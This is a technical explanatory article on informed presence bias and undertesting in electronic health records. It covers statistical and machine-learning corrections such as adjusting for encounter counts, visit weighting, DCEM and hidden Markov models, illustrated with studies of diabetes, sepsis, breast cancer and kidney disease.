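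The odds ratio between depression and diabetes fell from 2.15 to 1.36 when encounters were counted. Catalog of Bias' *Informed presence bias* describes this as a 37% decrease. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and the excess above 1 fell by more than two-thirds.

Patients with recorded depression had a median of 38 encounters, against 6 for patients without it. For weight loss, the medians were 45 and 7. Sick people visit more often, and more visits lead to more diagnoses, but the medians can't separate these two effects. Goldstein's team thought the encounter count could help account for both, because it measures the opportunity for diagnosis and is also a rough proxy for general illness.

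Training a diagnosis model to predict the depression code does not favour 2.37 over 3.98. Adding the encounter count as an input would probably help the model predict the code, but it would not help it find depression in people who seldom see a doctor.

### When the bias is large

According to a summary of the 2016 paper on the health economics blog Healthcare Economist, the bias arises when the record often misses a diagnosis, and it gets worse when the illness itself leads people to seek care. The summary cites a separate study by Quan and colleagues, who measured how well diagnosis codes captured 32 conditions. Sensitivity ranged from 9.3% for weight loss to 83.1% for metastatic cancer, and was 56.3% for depression.

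An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people. In the first row of the table below, half the population makes 6 visits and half makes 38, regardless of illness. In the second row, everyone with the first disease makes 38 visits and everyone else makes 6. Each visit has a fixed chance of detecting each disease the patient has. The cells give the odds ratio between the two recorded diagnoses, which would be 1 if the records were complete.

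| | 20% chance of detection per visit | 1% chance of detection per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits unrelated to illness | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| One disease brings people in | 1.39 | 4.24 |

If each visit has a 20% chance of detecting a disease, six visits detect most cases, so 32 more add relatively little. At 1%, six visits detect 6% of cases and 38 detect 32%, and the diseases seem related because people with more visits are more likely to have both on record. Comparing only people with the same number of visits brings all four odds ratios back to 1. Goldstein's simulations also showed that adjustment can remove the bias, and that it matters most for diagnoses with low sensitivity.

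The correction works so well here partly because the diseases are unrelated and nobody receives a false code. *On the Nature of Informative Presence Bias* (2022) treats informed presence as misclassification that places ill people in the healthy group. Adjusting for visits does not reclassify them, so it may not fully correct the bias. Overdiagnosis also changes the conditions under which the bias appears.

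### M-bias

Goldstein and colleagues also warned that adjusting for encounters could create a false association, known as M-bias. Suppose that a family history of diabetes raises a person's risk of diabetes and also makes them go for more check-ups. Bereavement raises the risk of depression and also leads to more appointments. The arrows run like this:

diabetes ← family history → visits ← bereavement → depression

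If the two causes are drawn above the other three variables, the arrows form a letter M. Visits are a collider on this path, so the path creates no association between diabetes and depression unless the analysis adjusts for visits. Among people with the same number of visits, however, those without a family history of diabetes are more likely to have come because of a bereavement. Adjusting for visits therefore makes diabetes and depression appear to protect against each other.

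M-bias is usually small because it has to pass through several steps. Suppose a fifth of people have a family history of diabetes and, independently, a fifth are bereaved. The family history doubles the risk of diabetes from 10% to 20%, and bereavement does the same for depression. Either one raises the chance of being a frequent visitor from 20% to 50%, and both together raise it to 80%. Among frequent visitors, the odds ratio between diabetes and depression is then 0.98 instead of 1. *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies* (2012) likewise found in simulations that M-bias had little impact unless the collider was very strongly linked to the unmeasured causes, with relative risks above 8. Where a collider is also an important confounder, the paper recommends prioritising control of the confounding. Goldstein's team took a similar view of encounters.

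That argument is less reassuring if the diseases cause the visits. If diabetes and depression replace family history and bereavement in the example, with the same effects on visits, adjustment turns an odds ratio of 1 into 0.64. Duke's medians of 38 and 6 encounters are far enough apart that illness could have caused many of the visits. The true association between depression and diabetes could therefore be higher than 1.36, though the incomplete codes make it hard to say by how much.

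*Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* adjusts for visits only as a secondary check, because its records did not show the order of events clearly enough to tell whether utilisation was a cause or a consequence of many of the diagnoses. At Stanford, patients with recurrent pregnancy loss had a median of 31 visits against 14 for the comparison patients, and adjustment reduced the associations noticeably. At the University of California, San Francisco, the medians were 42.5 and 41, and adjustment changed little. Comparing the medians first is an easy way to find out whether adjustment matters.

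### Where the encounters happened

Counting encounters treats a hospital stay and a routine appointment as equal. Goldstein's lecture illustrates the problem with HbA1c tests. A higher HbA1c was associated with a slightly higher rate of heart attacks, with a hazard ratio (a ratio of rates over time) of 1.06. After adjustment for where the test took place, the hazard ratio was 0.97 and there was no clear association. It was 1.07 using only outpatient tests and 0.94 using only emergency department tests. Emergency staff probably order the test for different reasons, so the same result comes from a different kind of patient.

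The second example is the association between cancer and diabetes at different Duke facilities. The odds ratio was 1.46 at the main medical centre, 0.89 at a second hospital and 1.08 at a community health centre, and only the first differed clearly from 1. Across all facilities combined, it was 1.69, higher than at any of the three. One possible reason is that a patient may get one diagnosis at the health centre and the other at the hospital, so neither site's records contain both. Another is that the facilities serve different populations, and combining them mixes those differences into the result.

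Large hospitals also receive patients from far away. Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein (2017), in *Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data*, call the resulting distortion admixture bias. At a heart catheterisation laboratory, referred patients were younger than local patients and had fewer other illnesses, but they had more severe valve disease and more follow-up procedures. A model trained without referral status could show an effect of age that is actually due to referral patterns.

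### Minimum-visit rules

Researchers can exclude people with too few visits instead of adjusting for the number of visits. Goldstein recommends defining a local population as patients who live in the area the health system serves and have a certain number of primary care appointments. This makes a missing diagnosis more informative but, as in the Massachusetts practice groups, changes who is in the data.

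Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection*, measured the effect of such rules at three health systems in the American Midwest. They started with adults who had at least two visits in 2016 and raised the minimum one visit at a time to six, keeping their disease definitions the same. Requiring six visits nearly halved the sample at every site. The table shows recorded prevalence among people aged 46 to 65 when the minimum was two visits and when it was six.

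| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.13% → 0.22% | 0.30% → 0.48% | 0.32% → 0.44% |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 1.03% → 1.61% | 3.20% → 5.10% | 3.48% → 4.92% |
| Persistent asthma | 0.98% → 1.48% | 1.97% → 2.94% | 2.34% → 3.35% |

Every figure rose by 38% to 69%. If this age group also shrank by about half, the stricter rule kept roughly 70% to 85% of recorded cases but only about half of the patients. The rise varied so much between sites and diseases that no single correction would work everywhere. Rasmussen-Torvik and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report results for several minimum encounter counts.

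Rules that require enough data of a particular kind have a similar effect. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at Columbia University's medical centre and two affiliated hospitals. Most illness scores are calculated from the record, so they depend on how full it is. This may be one reason why adjusting for other illnesses did less at Duke than adjusting for encounters. The study instead used the anaesthetist's rating of each patient, which draws on an examination and other sources as well as the record. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors, patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results in the previous year as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

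About a quarter of the 10,000 had no laboratory results for that year, and more than half had no medication orders, so a rule requiring either would discard many people. It would also favour pregnant women, because patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with circulatory disease. Catalog of Bias uses recorded depression in pregnant women as its example of informed presence.

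A minimum-visit rule also removes a larger share of a group that visits less. Suppose one group averages two visits a year and another averages six, with visits falling at random through the year. A minimum of two visits excludes 41% of the first group and 2% of the second. A minimum of six keeps less than 2% of the first group and 55% of the second. The few people kept from the first group are probably far sicker than the rest of it, so a model trained on them would learn from patients who don't represent the group.

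A low minimum has the opposite weakness, because it leaves most of the difference in visits. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* criticises a study that compared vaccinated children, who had about seven visits a year, with unvaccinated children, who had about two. The study included only children with at least one encounter, which did not remove this gap. The vaccinated children had higher recorded rates of common, mild conditions but not of rare, severe ones such as cancer. That pattern fits a difference in the chance of diagnosis, since parents and doctors rarely miss a child's cancer for long.

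### Adjusting for the count

In the simplest correction, the researcher counts each patient's encounters over a fixed period and adds the count to the regression:

log odds of recorded depression = b₀ + b₁ × weight loss + b₂ × age + b₃ × sex + b₄ × encounters

The adjusted odds ratio for weight loss is exp(b₁). The formula assumes that each extra encounter changes the log odds by the same amount, so going from 0 to 5 encounters has the same effect as going from 40 to 45. That is implausible for a disease that most patients have on record by their tenth visit. Grouping the counts into bands avoids this assumption.

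The count should also stop before the diagnosis, to exclude later check-ups. Hiatt and colleagues add that one adjustment often can't suit every disease in a study, because diagnoses differ in sensitivity and specificity.

Conderino and colleagues, whose asthma and diabetes figures showed how well this correction can work, also estimated the association between race or ethnicity and diabetes. Their results were largely similar to those from health surveys whichever method they used, although the unadjusted odds ratio for Latino patients looked slightly too high. So in the same data, informed presence can badly distort the link between two diagnoses but hardly affect the link between a diagnosis and a demographic group.

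### Weighting by the probability of a visit

Weighting keeps the encounter count out of the regression. It gives more weight to the data of people who were unlikely to come in, so that they also represent similar people who did not come. Kalia, Saarela and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder*, apply the method to diabetes drugs and HbA1c in primary care. Leaving aside the separate weights they use for treatment, it has four steps:

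1. Divide the follow-up period into equal intervals and note whether each patient had a visit in each one.
2. Estimate the probability of a visit in each interval from the patient's history up to that point, including earlier visits, test results and treatments.
3. Weight each observation by the inverse of that probability.
4. Fit the regression of interest to the weighted data.

Suppose last year's tests showed high glucose in 200 of 1,000 patients and normal glucose in the other 800. This year 160 of the first group and 200 of the second come in. Half of the high-glucose patients and 5% of the others have a complication, and these rates are the same for patients who come in and those who don't. The true rate is 14%, but among the 360 patients who come in it is 25%. The high-glucose patients had an 80% chance of a visit, so each one who came in gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The others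 had a 25% chance, so each one who came in gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. The weighted sample again represents 1,000 people, and its rate is 14%.

The method multiplies each patient's weights together across intervals, so a few unlikely visits can give one patient a very large influence. Kalia and colleagues stabilise the weights by replacing the 1 in each numerator with the probability of a visit given only the parts of the history that don't change over time. They then calibrate the weights so that visits in the weighted sample have no association with patients' measured history and the average weight is 1.

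The method works only if the measured history contains everything that affects both visits and outcomes. In the example, if the 200 normal-glucose patients came in because they felt unwell, they would have more complications than the 600 who stayed at home, and the weighted rate would be too high. Kalia and colleagues limit their analysis to patients whose visits follow a schedule that depends on their recorded health. This is reasonable for diabetes, but less so for someone who puts off appointments because of cost and comes in only when the pain gets bad. Each patient must also have some chance of a visit in every interval, because weighting cannot represent people who never come.

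### Repeated measurements

Irregular visits cause a slightly different problem when the outcome is a test result that changes over time. Goldstein simulated a biomarker (a measurement such as blood pressure or glucose) in patients whose health affected when they came to the clinic. Their visits biased the estimates only when the biomarker was related to the outcome, so irregular visits could exaggerate an association but not create one, unlike in the example of two unrelated diagnoses.

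Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for such data in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*. When both the exposure and the outcome affect whether a visit or test takes place, the visit process is a collider, and analysing only the recorded results conditions on it. They recommend drawing the expected process as a diagram, checking whether the timing of observations depends on the outcome, and accounting for any such dependence in the analysis.

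One analysis examined whether steroids raised the rate of cytomegalovirus infection in the blood of 271 children who had received organ transplants. Doctors tested some of the children for the infection more often than others. A simple analysis gave a rate ratio of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.28). The team then used inverse intensity weighting, which bases the weights on the rate of testing at each moment instead of the probability of a visit in an interval. The rate ratio fell to 1.37 (0.73 to 2.57). It was 1.40 with multiple outputation, a resampling method that repeatedly discards some of the observations from heavily tested periods and averages the results.

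The correction changed a statistically significant result into an inconclusive one. But the intervals overlap heavily and the true ratio is unknown, so the example is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that 1.37 is right. Such corrections were rare in the 44 studies that *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* reviewed, and only one study used a method designed for informative visit times.

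Weighting for visits doesn't account for patients who attend but aren't tested. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) models visits and testing as two stages, together with the biomarker itself. A person's health affects whether they visit, and the clinician's judgement then affects whether the biomarker is measured. In simulations, the method recovered the correct effects when both kinds of selection were present, while existing methods did not. The second stage matters for comparisons between demographic groups because that is where undertesting happens.

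### Learned stand-ins for missing confounders

All these methods need measurements of the relevant history. Liu, Li and Yu (2022), in *Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder*, tried to infer the missing confounders, such as living habits or economic status, from the record. Their model, PriMeD, first trains one neural network to compress each patient's clinical data into a short list of numbers, and a second to reconstruct the data from that list and the patient's demographic attributes. Another network then predicts the outcome from the clinical data, the demographic attributes and the list, which stands in for the unmeasured confounders.

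The first stage weights each patient by 1 divided by the product of the frequencies of their attributes, so that large groups don't dominate it. A patient whose sex makes up 40% of the data and whose insurance type makes up 10% gets a weight of 1/(0.4 × 0.1), or 25. The weights correct for how many people from each group are in the data and don't depend on how often those people visit.

Liu and colleagues tested PriMeD on predicting deaths among patients admitted to a Boston hospital. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PriMeD scored slightly higher than an ordinary neural network, at 0.701 against 0.698. The ordinary network's AUROC differed by only 0.016 between patients with public and private insurance, and PriMeD reduced that gap slightly, to less than 0.012.

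PriMeD has no variable for visits. Because visits affect what is in the clinical data, its stand-in for confounders may partly measure how often a patient sees a doctor, but this is hard to tell because the numbers in it are unlabelled. Comparing the model's errors among patients with similar numbers of visits would be a more direct check. Hospital deaths are also an easy test in one respect, because hospitals seldom fail to record them and PriMeD does not correct for diagnoses missing from its training labels.

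## Untested patients labelled as healthy

Adjusting for visits does not correct the label of a patient who attends but never gets the relevant test. Several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never has one is labelled as not having sepsis. Developers accept this because reviewing thousands of charts by hand costs too much, and because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else.

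*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term disparate censorship for a difference in testing rates between groups. In statistics, a censored value is one the researcher can't see. Here, the censored value is the true condition of each untested patient, which the developer replaces with a negative label.

When one group is tested less than another, a larger share of its cases is labelled as healthy, so a model trained on these labels may underestimate that group's risk. If clinicians then use the model's predictions to decide whom to test, the group gets even fewer tests, and more of its cases are mislabelled in the next set of training data.

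### Defining undertesting

T is 1 for a patient who gets the test and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier causal graph, A is the group, Z the true disease and R the recorded label. With a perfect test, R = Z × T, so only ill patients who get the test have a positive label.

Disparate censorship means that the overall testing rates differ:

P(T = 1 | A = 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | A = 1)

Undertesting is a difference between people at the same risk. Let r be a person's probability of disease given their features. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

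∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, A = 0) − P(T = 1 | r, A = 1)) dr > 0

The integral adds up group 1's shortfall in testing across all levels of risk and leaves out any level at which group 1 gets more tests. Two groups can therefore each count as undertested relative to the other, for example if clinicians tested fewer high-risk women than high-risk men but more low-risk women than low-risk men.

A group can be undertested even when it is tested at the same rate as another group. If 20 of every 100 people are ill in one group and 10 of every 100 in another, and clinicians test the 15 sickest of every 100 in each, they find every case in the healthier group but miss five per 100 in the sicker one. Testing rates can also differ without undertesting, for example when clinicians test 30-year-olds less often than 70-year-olds because fewer 30-year-olds are at risk.

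Labelling untested patients as healthy introduces errors only if some of them have the disease. Chang and colleagues mention clinicians' biases, access to care and patients' consent as possible causes of undertesting.

### When unequal testing harms a model

Chang and colleagues measured AUROC within each group and across groups. The cross-group version is the probability that a model ranks a random ill person from one group above a random healthy person from the other. They found that the effect of undertesting depends on how else the groups differ.

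Undertesting causes no performance gap between two groups if they have the same mix of features and the same risk for any given features. A model that doesn't use group membership can't distinguish the groups, so it performs the same in both.

Suppose instead that people with the same features have the same risk, but one group has more people with high-risk features. It then matters which group clinicians undertest. In Chang and colleagues' proof, the features separate ill from healthy people perfectly, and clinicians test everyone above a risk threshold plus a small random share of everyone else. If the threshold is higher for the lower-risk group, a model trained on the incomplete labels still learns to rank patients correctly, given enough data. The chance of missing a case never increases with risk, so higher-risk people are still more likely to have a positive label.

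Recorded diagnoses can become rarer as true risk rises if clinicians use a higher risk threshold for testing the high-risk group. Between the two thresholds, they test everyone in the low-risk group but few people in the high-risk group. As risk rises across this range, the high-risk group makes up a growing share of patients, so clinicians miss a growing share of cases.

Chang and colleagues checked this with simulated patients, whose true disease status they knew. They trained each model on 2,000 patients with ten features. The table shows AUROC for predicting true disease when clinicians tested every ill patient and when they applied the simulation's highest testing threshold to one group.

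| Undertested group | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group | Lower of the two cross-group AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.957 |
| Low-risk group | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.937 |
| High-risk group | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.770 |

Undertesting the low-risk group did little harm, but undertesting the high-risk group made predictions worse for both. In the second case, AUROC fell more for the low-risk group, even though clinicians had tested all its ill members. This is probably because the two groups shared one model. Ill people in the low-risk group mostly had moderately high-risk features. Most people with those features belonged to the high-risk group and had false negative labels, so the model learned to associate the features with being healthy.

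The simulation is extreme because about two-thirds of the high-risk group had false negative labels at this threshold. A lower threshold mislabelled about 38% of the group, and the three figures in the bottom row were then 0.964, 0.977 and 0.915.

The link between features and disease can also differ between groups. For example, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. If clinicians decide whom to test using criteria that suit men, they can miss even high-risk women. In another simulation, Chang and colleagues rotated the boundary between ill and healthy people by 90 degrees in one group, which changed how four of the ten features related to disease. That group's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.914 when both groups had the same testing threshold, and to 0.763 when clinicians also applied the highest threshold to that group.

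Without the rotation, the highest threshold alone cut the group's AUROC to 0.834. In theory, this gap would disappear with enough data, so it presumably reflects the small training sample. The guarantee is therefore of limited use for a group with few patients in the training data.

These results concern ranking only. A model can rank people in an undertested group correctly but underestimate all of their risks, so fewer of the ill people in the group reach the cut-off for a test or treatment.

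### Testing rates in a Boston hospital

Chang and colleagues then compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. For chest X-rays, they used only admissions from 2011 to 2016. The table shows the percentage of admissions in which clinicians ordered each test at least once.

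| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood count with white cell types | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| BNP (heart failure) | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| D-dimer (blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

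Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of the nine tests, with no clear difference for troponin T and D-dimer. Black patients were about 14% less likely than White patients to have a blood culture, so if sepsis were equally common in both groups, labels that depend on cultures would probably miss more of it in Black patients.

As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison shows disparate censorship but not undertesting, because it doesn't account for how ill the patients were. Black Americans visit emergency departments at a higher rate, so some of their admissions may be for less serious problems, in which case fewer tests per admission could be appropriate.

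### Low risk or low testing

Suppose 4% of one group and 8% of another have a recorded diagnosis. The true prevalence might be 10% in both, with clinicians testing 40% of ill people in the first group and 80% in the second. Or it might be 5% in the first and 10% in the second, with clinicians testing 80% of ill people in both. The labels would be the same in either case, and a model trained on them would learn that the condition is twice as common in the second group, which is true only in the second case. The share of tests that come back positive can't show which case is true, because clinicians choose whom to test. Any correction therefore needs an assumption, or information from outside the labels.

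The simplest correction is to train only on patients who had the test. This works if clinicians' choices about whom to test depend only on what is in the record, because patients with the same record then have the same risk whether or not they were tested. Statisticians would call the untested patients' outcomes "missing at random" in this case (*Beyond the Training Distribution*, 2026).

Doctors see things that they don't record, such as how much pain a patient is in (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023, *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*). If doctors test the patients who look worse, tested patients are sicker than untested patients with identical records, so a model trained only on tested patients overestimates the risk of untested patients.

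### Estimating labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep untested patients in the training data but replace their negative labels with estimated probabilities of disease. Their method, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM), assumes that group membership affects who gets tested, but that patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill whatever their group. If the two groups in the 4% and 8% example had the same features, DCEM would attribute the whole difference to testing.

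The method has five steps:

1. Train a risk model on tested patients only.
2. Train another model to predict each patient's probability of getting a test, t, from their features and group.
3. Label each tested patient with their test result, and each untested patient with the risk model's current estimate, q.
4. Retrain the risk model on all patients, with an extra penalty that depends on t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

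For an untested patient, the penalty in step 4 is −q × log(1 − p × t), where p is the new risk estimate and t is the patient's chance of being tested. The penalty lowers p more when t is high. If q is 0.30, the best value of p after one round is 0.294 for a patient with a 10% chance of a test and 0.245 for a patient with an 80% chance. Estimates therefore fall most for features typical of heavily tested patients. This raises undertested patients in the ranking, which counteracts the bias in the labels.

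The strength of this push depends partly on a design choice. Chang and Wiens show that the penalty would disappear for untested patients if the calculation used whether each patient was tested instead of their predicted probability of being tested. The method would then no longer counteract the bias.

In their main simulation, clinicians tested 25% of patients, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to be tested. Undertesting the high-risk group in this way did the most damage in the 2022 simulations. When the researchers repeated the simulation with different relationships between features and disease, labelling untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657. DCEM raised this to 0.787, but training on tested patients only did better, at 0.815.

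DCEM was more consistent, with a worst result of 0.768 compared with 0.623 for training on tested patients only. It also produced smaller gaps between groups, which Chang and Wiens measured as the area between the two groups' ROC curves (plots of sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off). The worst gap was 0.060 for DCEM and 0.083 for the tested-only model. Training on tested patients was good enough when clinicians tested most patients, but every method left large gaps when they tested very few.

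Chang and Wiens also tried to predict sepsis in 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier dataset from the same hospital. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded labels as the truth and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels. DCEM's gap between groups was 0.105. Three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps, although one of those ranked patients worse than chance. Even the model trained on the full labels did only moderately better than chance, so there was little room to tell the methods apart.

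In the main simulation, disease depended only on the features, as DCEM assumes, so it didn't test cases where group membership matters in other ways. If one group has more exposure to air pollution and this isn't in the record, DCEM would underestimate its members' risk, because it would give them the same risk as people in the other group with the same features. DCEM also assumes that clinicians don't base their choices on anything outside the record. It can't learn about kinds of patients whom clinicians never test, because they have no test results.

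### Using a known prevalence

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson allow for unrecorded information, such as a patient's visible pain. They give each person a risk score made up of the recorded features, X, and an unrecorded part, U:

risk score = b·X + U

probability of disease = σ(risk score)

probability of a test = σ(a × risk score + d·X)

σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient a measures how strongly testing follows risk, and the coefficients d represent influences on testing other than risk, such as screening programmes for certain ages or poor access to care. Because U affects both disease and testing, the absence of a test is some evidence of lower risk.

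This model is hard to estimate from records alone, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint sets the average risk in the whole population to a known figure. Under the expertise constraint, some features affect testing only through risk. For example, a patient's height should not affect whether a doctor tests for cancer, except by changing the risk of cancer.

They applied the method to breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women had a diagnosis of breast cancer. If none of the untested women had cancer, the overall rate would be about 1.5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 50%. Statistics on breast cancer suggested an overall rate of 2%, which implies a rate among untested women of

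(0.02 − 0.51 × 0.03) / 0.49 ≈ 1%

The result is sensitive to the prevalence figure. If the overall rate were 2.5%, the rate among untested women would be about 2%, twice the earlier estimate. When the prevalence is uncertain, the method can accept a range instead of a single figure.

Without the constraint, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts other research. British women usually get their first screening invitation at 50 or later, so younger women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk. The constraint corrected the error by using the fact that cancer is rare overall, which kept the model from assigning a similar risk to young women who had no mammogram.

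Predictions for untested women are difficult to check, but some of these women attended a later follow-up visit. Among them, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUROC in this group was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer models with comparable inputs. But the women who came back may not represent all untested women.

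The researchers did not apply the expertise constraint to race or deprivation, because access to care may affect testing in those groups. The model estimated that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but there were too few of them to rule out no difference.

One overall prevalence may not be enough to compare groups. In the earlier example, suppose the two groups are the same size and the overall prevalence is known to be 10%. This rules out true prevalences of 5% and 10%, but still allows 10% in both groups, or 5% in one and 15% in the other. Choosing between these requires the expertise constraint or a separate prevalence for each group. For diabetes, national surveys that test people's blood provide separate prevalences. Using a prevalence based on recorded diagnoses would bring back the original problem, unless nearly every case eventually gets a diagnosis.

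### Disease stage as a sign of delay

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, describe unequal underdiagnosis as "unsolvable with only core predictors and outcomes". They add records of negative test results and of disease stage at diagnosis. If a disease worsens over time and one group tends to be diagnosed at a later stage, clinicians have probably been testing that group less.

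Their method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between states that are not directly observed. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces visible signals with certain probabilities. Here the states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and people can only move forwards. In each period, the signal is a negative test, a positive test showing early disease, a positive test showing late disease, or no test.

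In the simulation, the stage at which disease is diagnosed reflects how often a group is tested. In each period, 10% of people with early disease progressed to late disease, and clinicians tested 10% of people with early disease in the well-monitored group and 5% in the underserved group. The chance of being tested before the disease progresses is therefore about 53% in the well-monitored group and 34% in the underserved group, so more of the underserved group's cases would be diagnosed late.

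Faster progression could produce the same pattern, so Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that the disease progresses at the same rate in everyone. They also assume that tests are perfect, that testing rates don't change over time, and that people with late disease get tested at the same rate in every group.

### The counterfactual diagnostic rate

The method estimates a counterfactual diagnostic rate, which is the rate at which a group would be diagnosed if its members kept their own risk of disease but clinicians tested them as often as people in a reference group. This rate is still lower than the true rate of disease, because clinicians miss cases in the reference group too.

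The researchers first fit the hidden Markov model to everyone's records. Then, for each undiagnosed person outside the reference group, they use the person's test history to estimate the probability that the person would have been diagnosed by the end of the study if tested at the reference group's rate. They rescale these probabilities so that the total number of cases is right, then use them to randomly assign each person a diagnosis or no diagnosis. People who already have a diagnosis keep it. Finally, the researchers train an ordinary logistic regression on the completed data.

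The main measure of the results is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases that occur divided by the number the model predicts. If a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk each, it predicts 100 cases. If 134 occur, the ratio is 1.34 and the model has underestimated risk. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are right on average, though they could still be wrong for individuals.

In the main simulation, the correction lowered the ratio in the underserved group from 1.34 to 1.02 (1.01 in the detailed results). Removing the group variable from the uncorrected model lowered it only to 1.30. The correction did not improve ranking, as AUROC was 0.70 in every case. The researchers then violated their assumptions one at a time.

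| Simulation | Ratio without correction | Ratio with correction |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses 30% faster in the underserved group | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Some people already have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Imperfect tests caused the largest errors. The model assumes that anyone who tests negative is healthy, so when late disease is found soon after a false negative, it overestimates how quickly the disease progressed. It estimated that 65% of early cases progressed in each period, when the true figure was 10%. When disease did progress faster in the underserved group, the model attributed some of the progression to delay and overcorrected. With either error, the corrected predictions were still closer to the truth than uncorrected ones.

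### Chronic kidney disease

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants with linked general practice records. Within five years, 3,524 of them were diagnosed, about four-fifths at a late stage. The negative results came from urine tests for albumin, a protein that leaks through damaged kidneys.

The odds of a urine test in any six months were 10.36 times as high for people with diabetes as for similar people without it. The odds were lower for women than for men (odds ratio 0.69), higher for non-White people (1.49) and slightly higher for people in the most deprived areas (1.11). The researchers suggest that illnesses missing from their data could explain the higher rates in non-White and deprived participants. The reference group was White men outside the most deprived areas who had diabetes, high blood pressure and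 cardiovascular disease, because the researchers expected them to have the shortest delays.

Among people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for an ordinary model and 1.01 for the corrected one. Among people with diabetes, the ratios were 1.13 and 1.01. The model's weight for diabetes also fell from 0.68 to 0.39, which suggests that diabetes had seemed such a strong risk factor partly because people with diabetes were tested more.

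Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the ordinary model widened the gap between men and women. The ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.36 for men and rose from 1.52 to 1.66 for women.

The ratio of 1.01 in the kidney data is much weaker evidence than the 1.02 in the simulation, where the researchers knew the true outcomes. The "observed" kidney cases included those that the hidden Markov model had filled in. The corrected model was trained on such filled-in outcomes, and a logistic regression's predictions add up to the number of cases in its training data, so a ratio near 1 was almost guaranteed.

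The uncorrected ratios are more informative because they show how many cases the method added. The ratio for the whole cohort was 1.51, which implies roughly 1,800 cases on top of the 3,524 recorded. Two other results, which the researchers say are consistent with earlier studies, give the estimates some support. The model put the average time from early to late disease at about four years, and estimated that 58% of people with the disease had a diagnosis by the end of the study.

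The method assumes that people with late disease are tested equally. This is least plausible for people who rarely see a doctor, because their late disease may also go undiagnosed. The method would then label some of these undiagnosed people as healthy. Checking this independently would require kidney tests from people whether or not a doctor had ordered one, like the enrolment blood assays that Jeong and colleagues used for diabetes and anaemia.

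## All of Us: when patients delay care

The corrections for undertesting infer from health records which patients have received too little care, but researchers can also ask patients directly. All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, enrols volunteers from all 50 states, surveys them about their health and, if they agree, links their answers to their records at participating hospitals and clinics. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) used these linked data to test whether people who have trouble getting care also have less complete records, and whether a diagnosis model works less well for them.

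### Who had trouble getting care

The sample was the 134,513 participants who had a linked record and had answered a survey about their access to care in the previous 12 months. The "cost-constrained care" group had some difficulty affording care. The "delayed care" group had put off care, for example because they couldn't take time off work. The "standard care" group reported neither problem.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
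|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62,454 | 57,654 | 46,582 |
| Average age | 59.4 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Women | 58.2% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Report type 2 diabetes (age-adjusted) | 7.7% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
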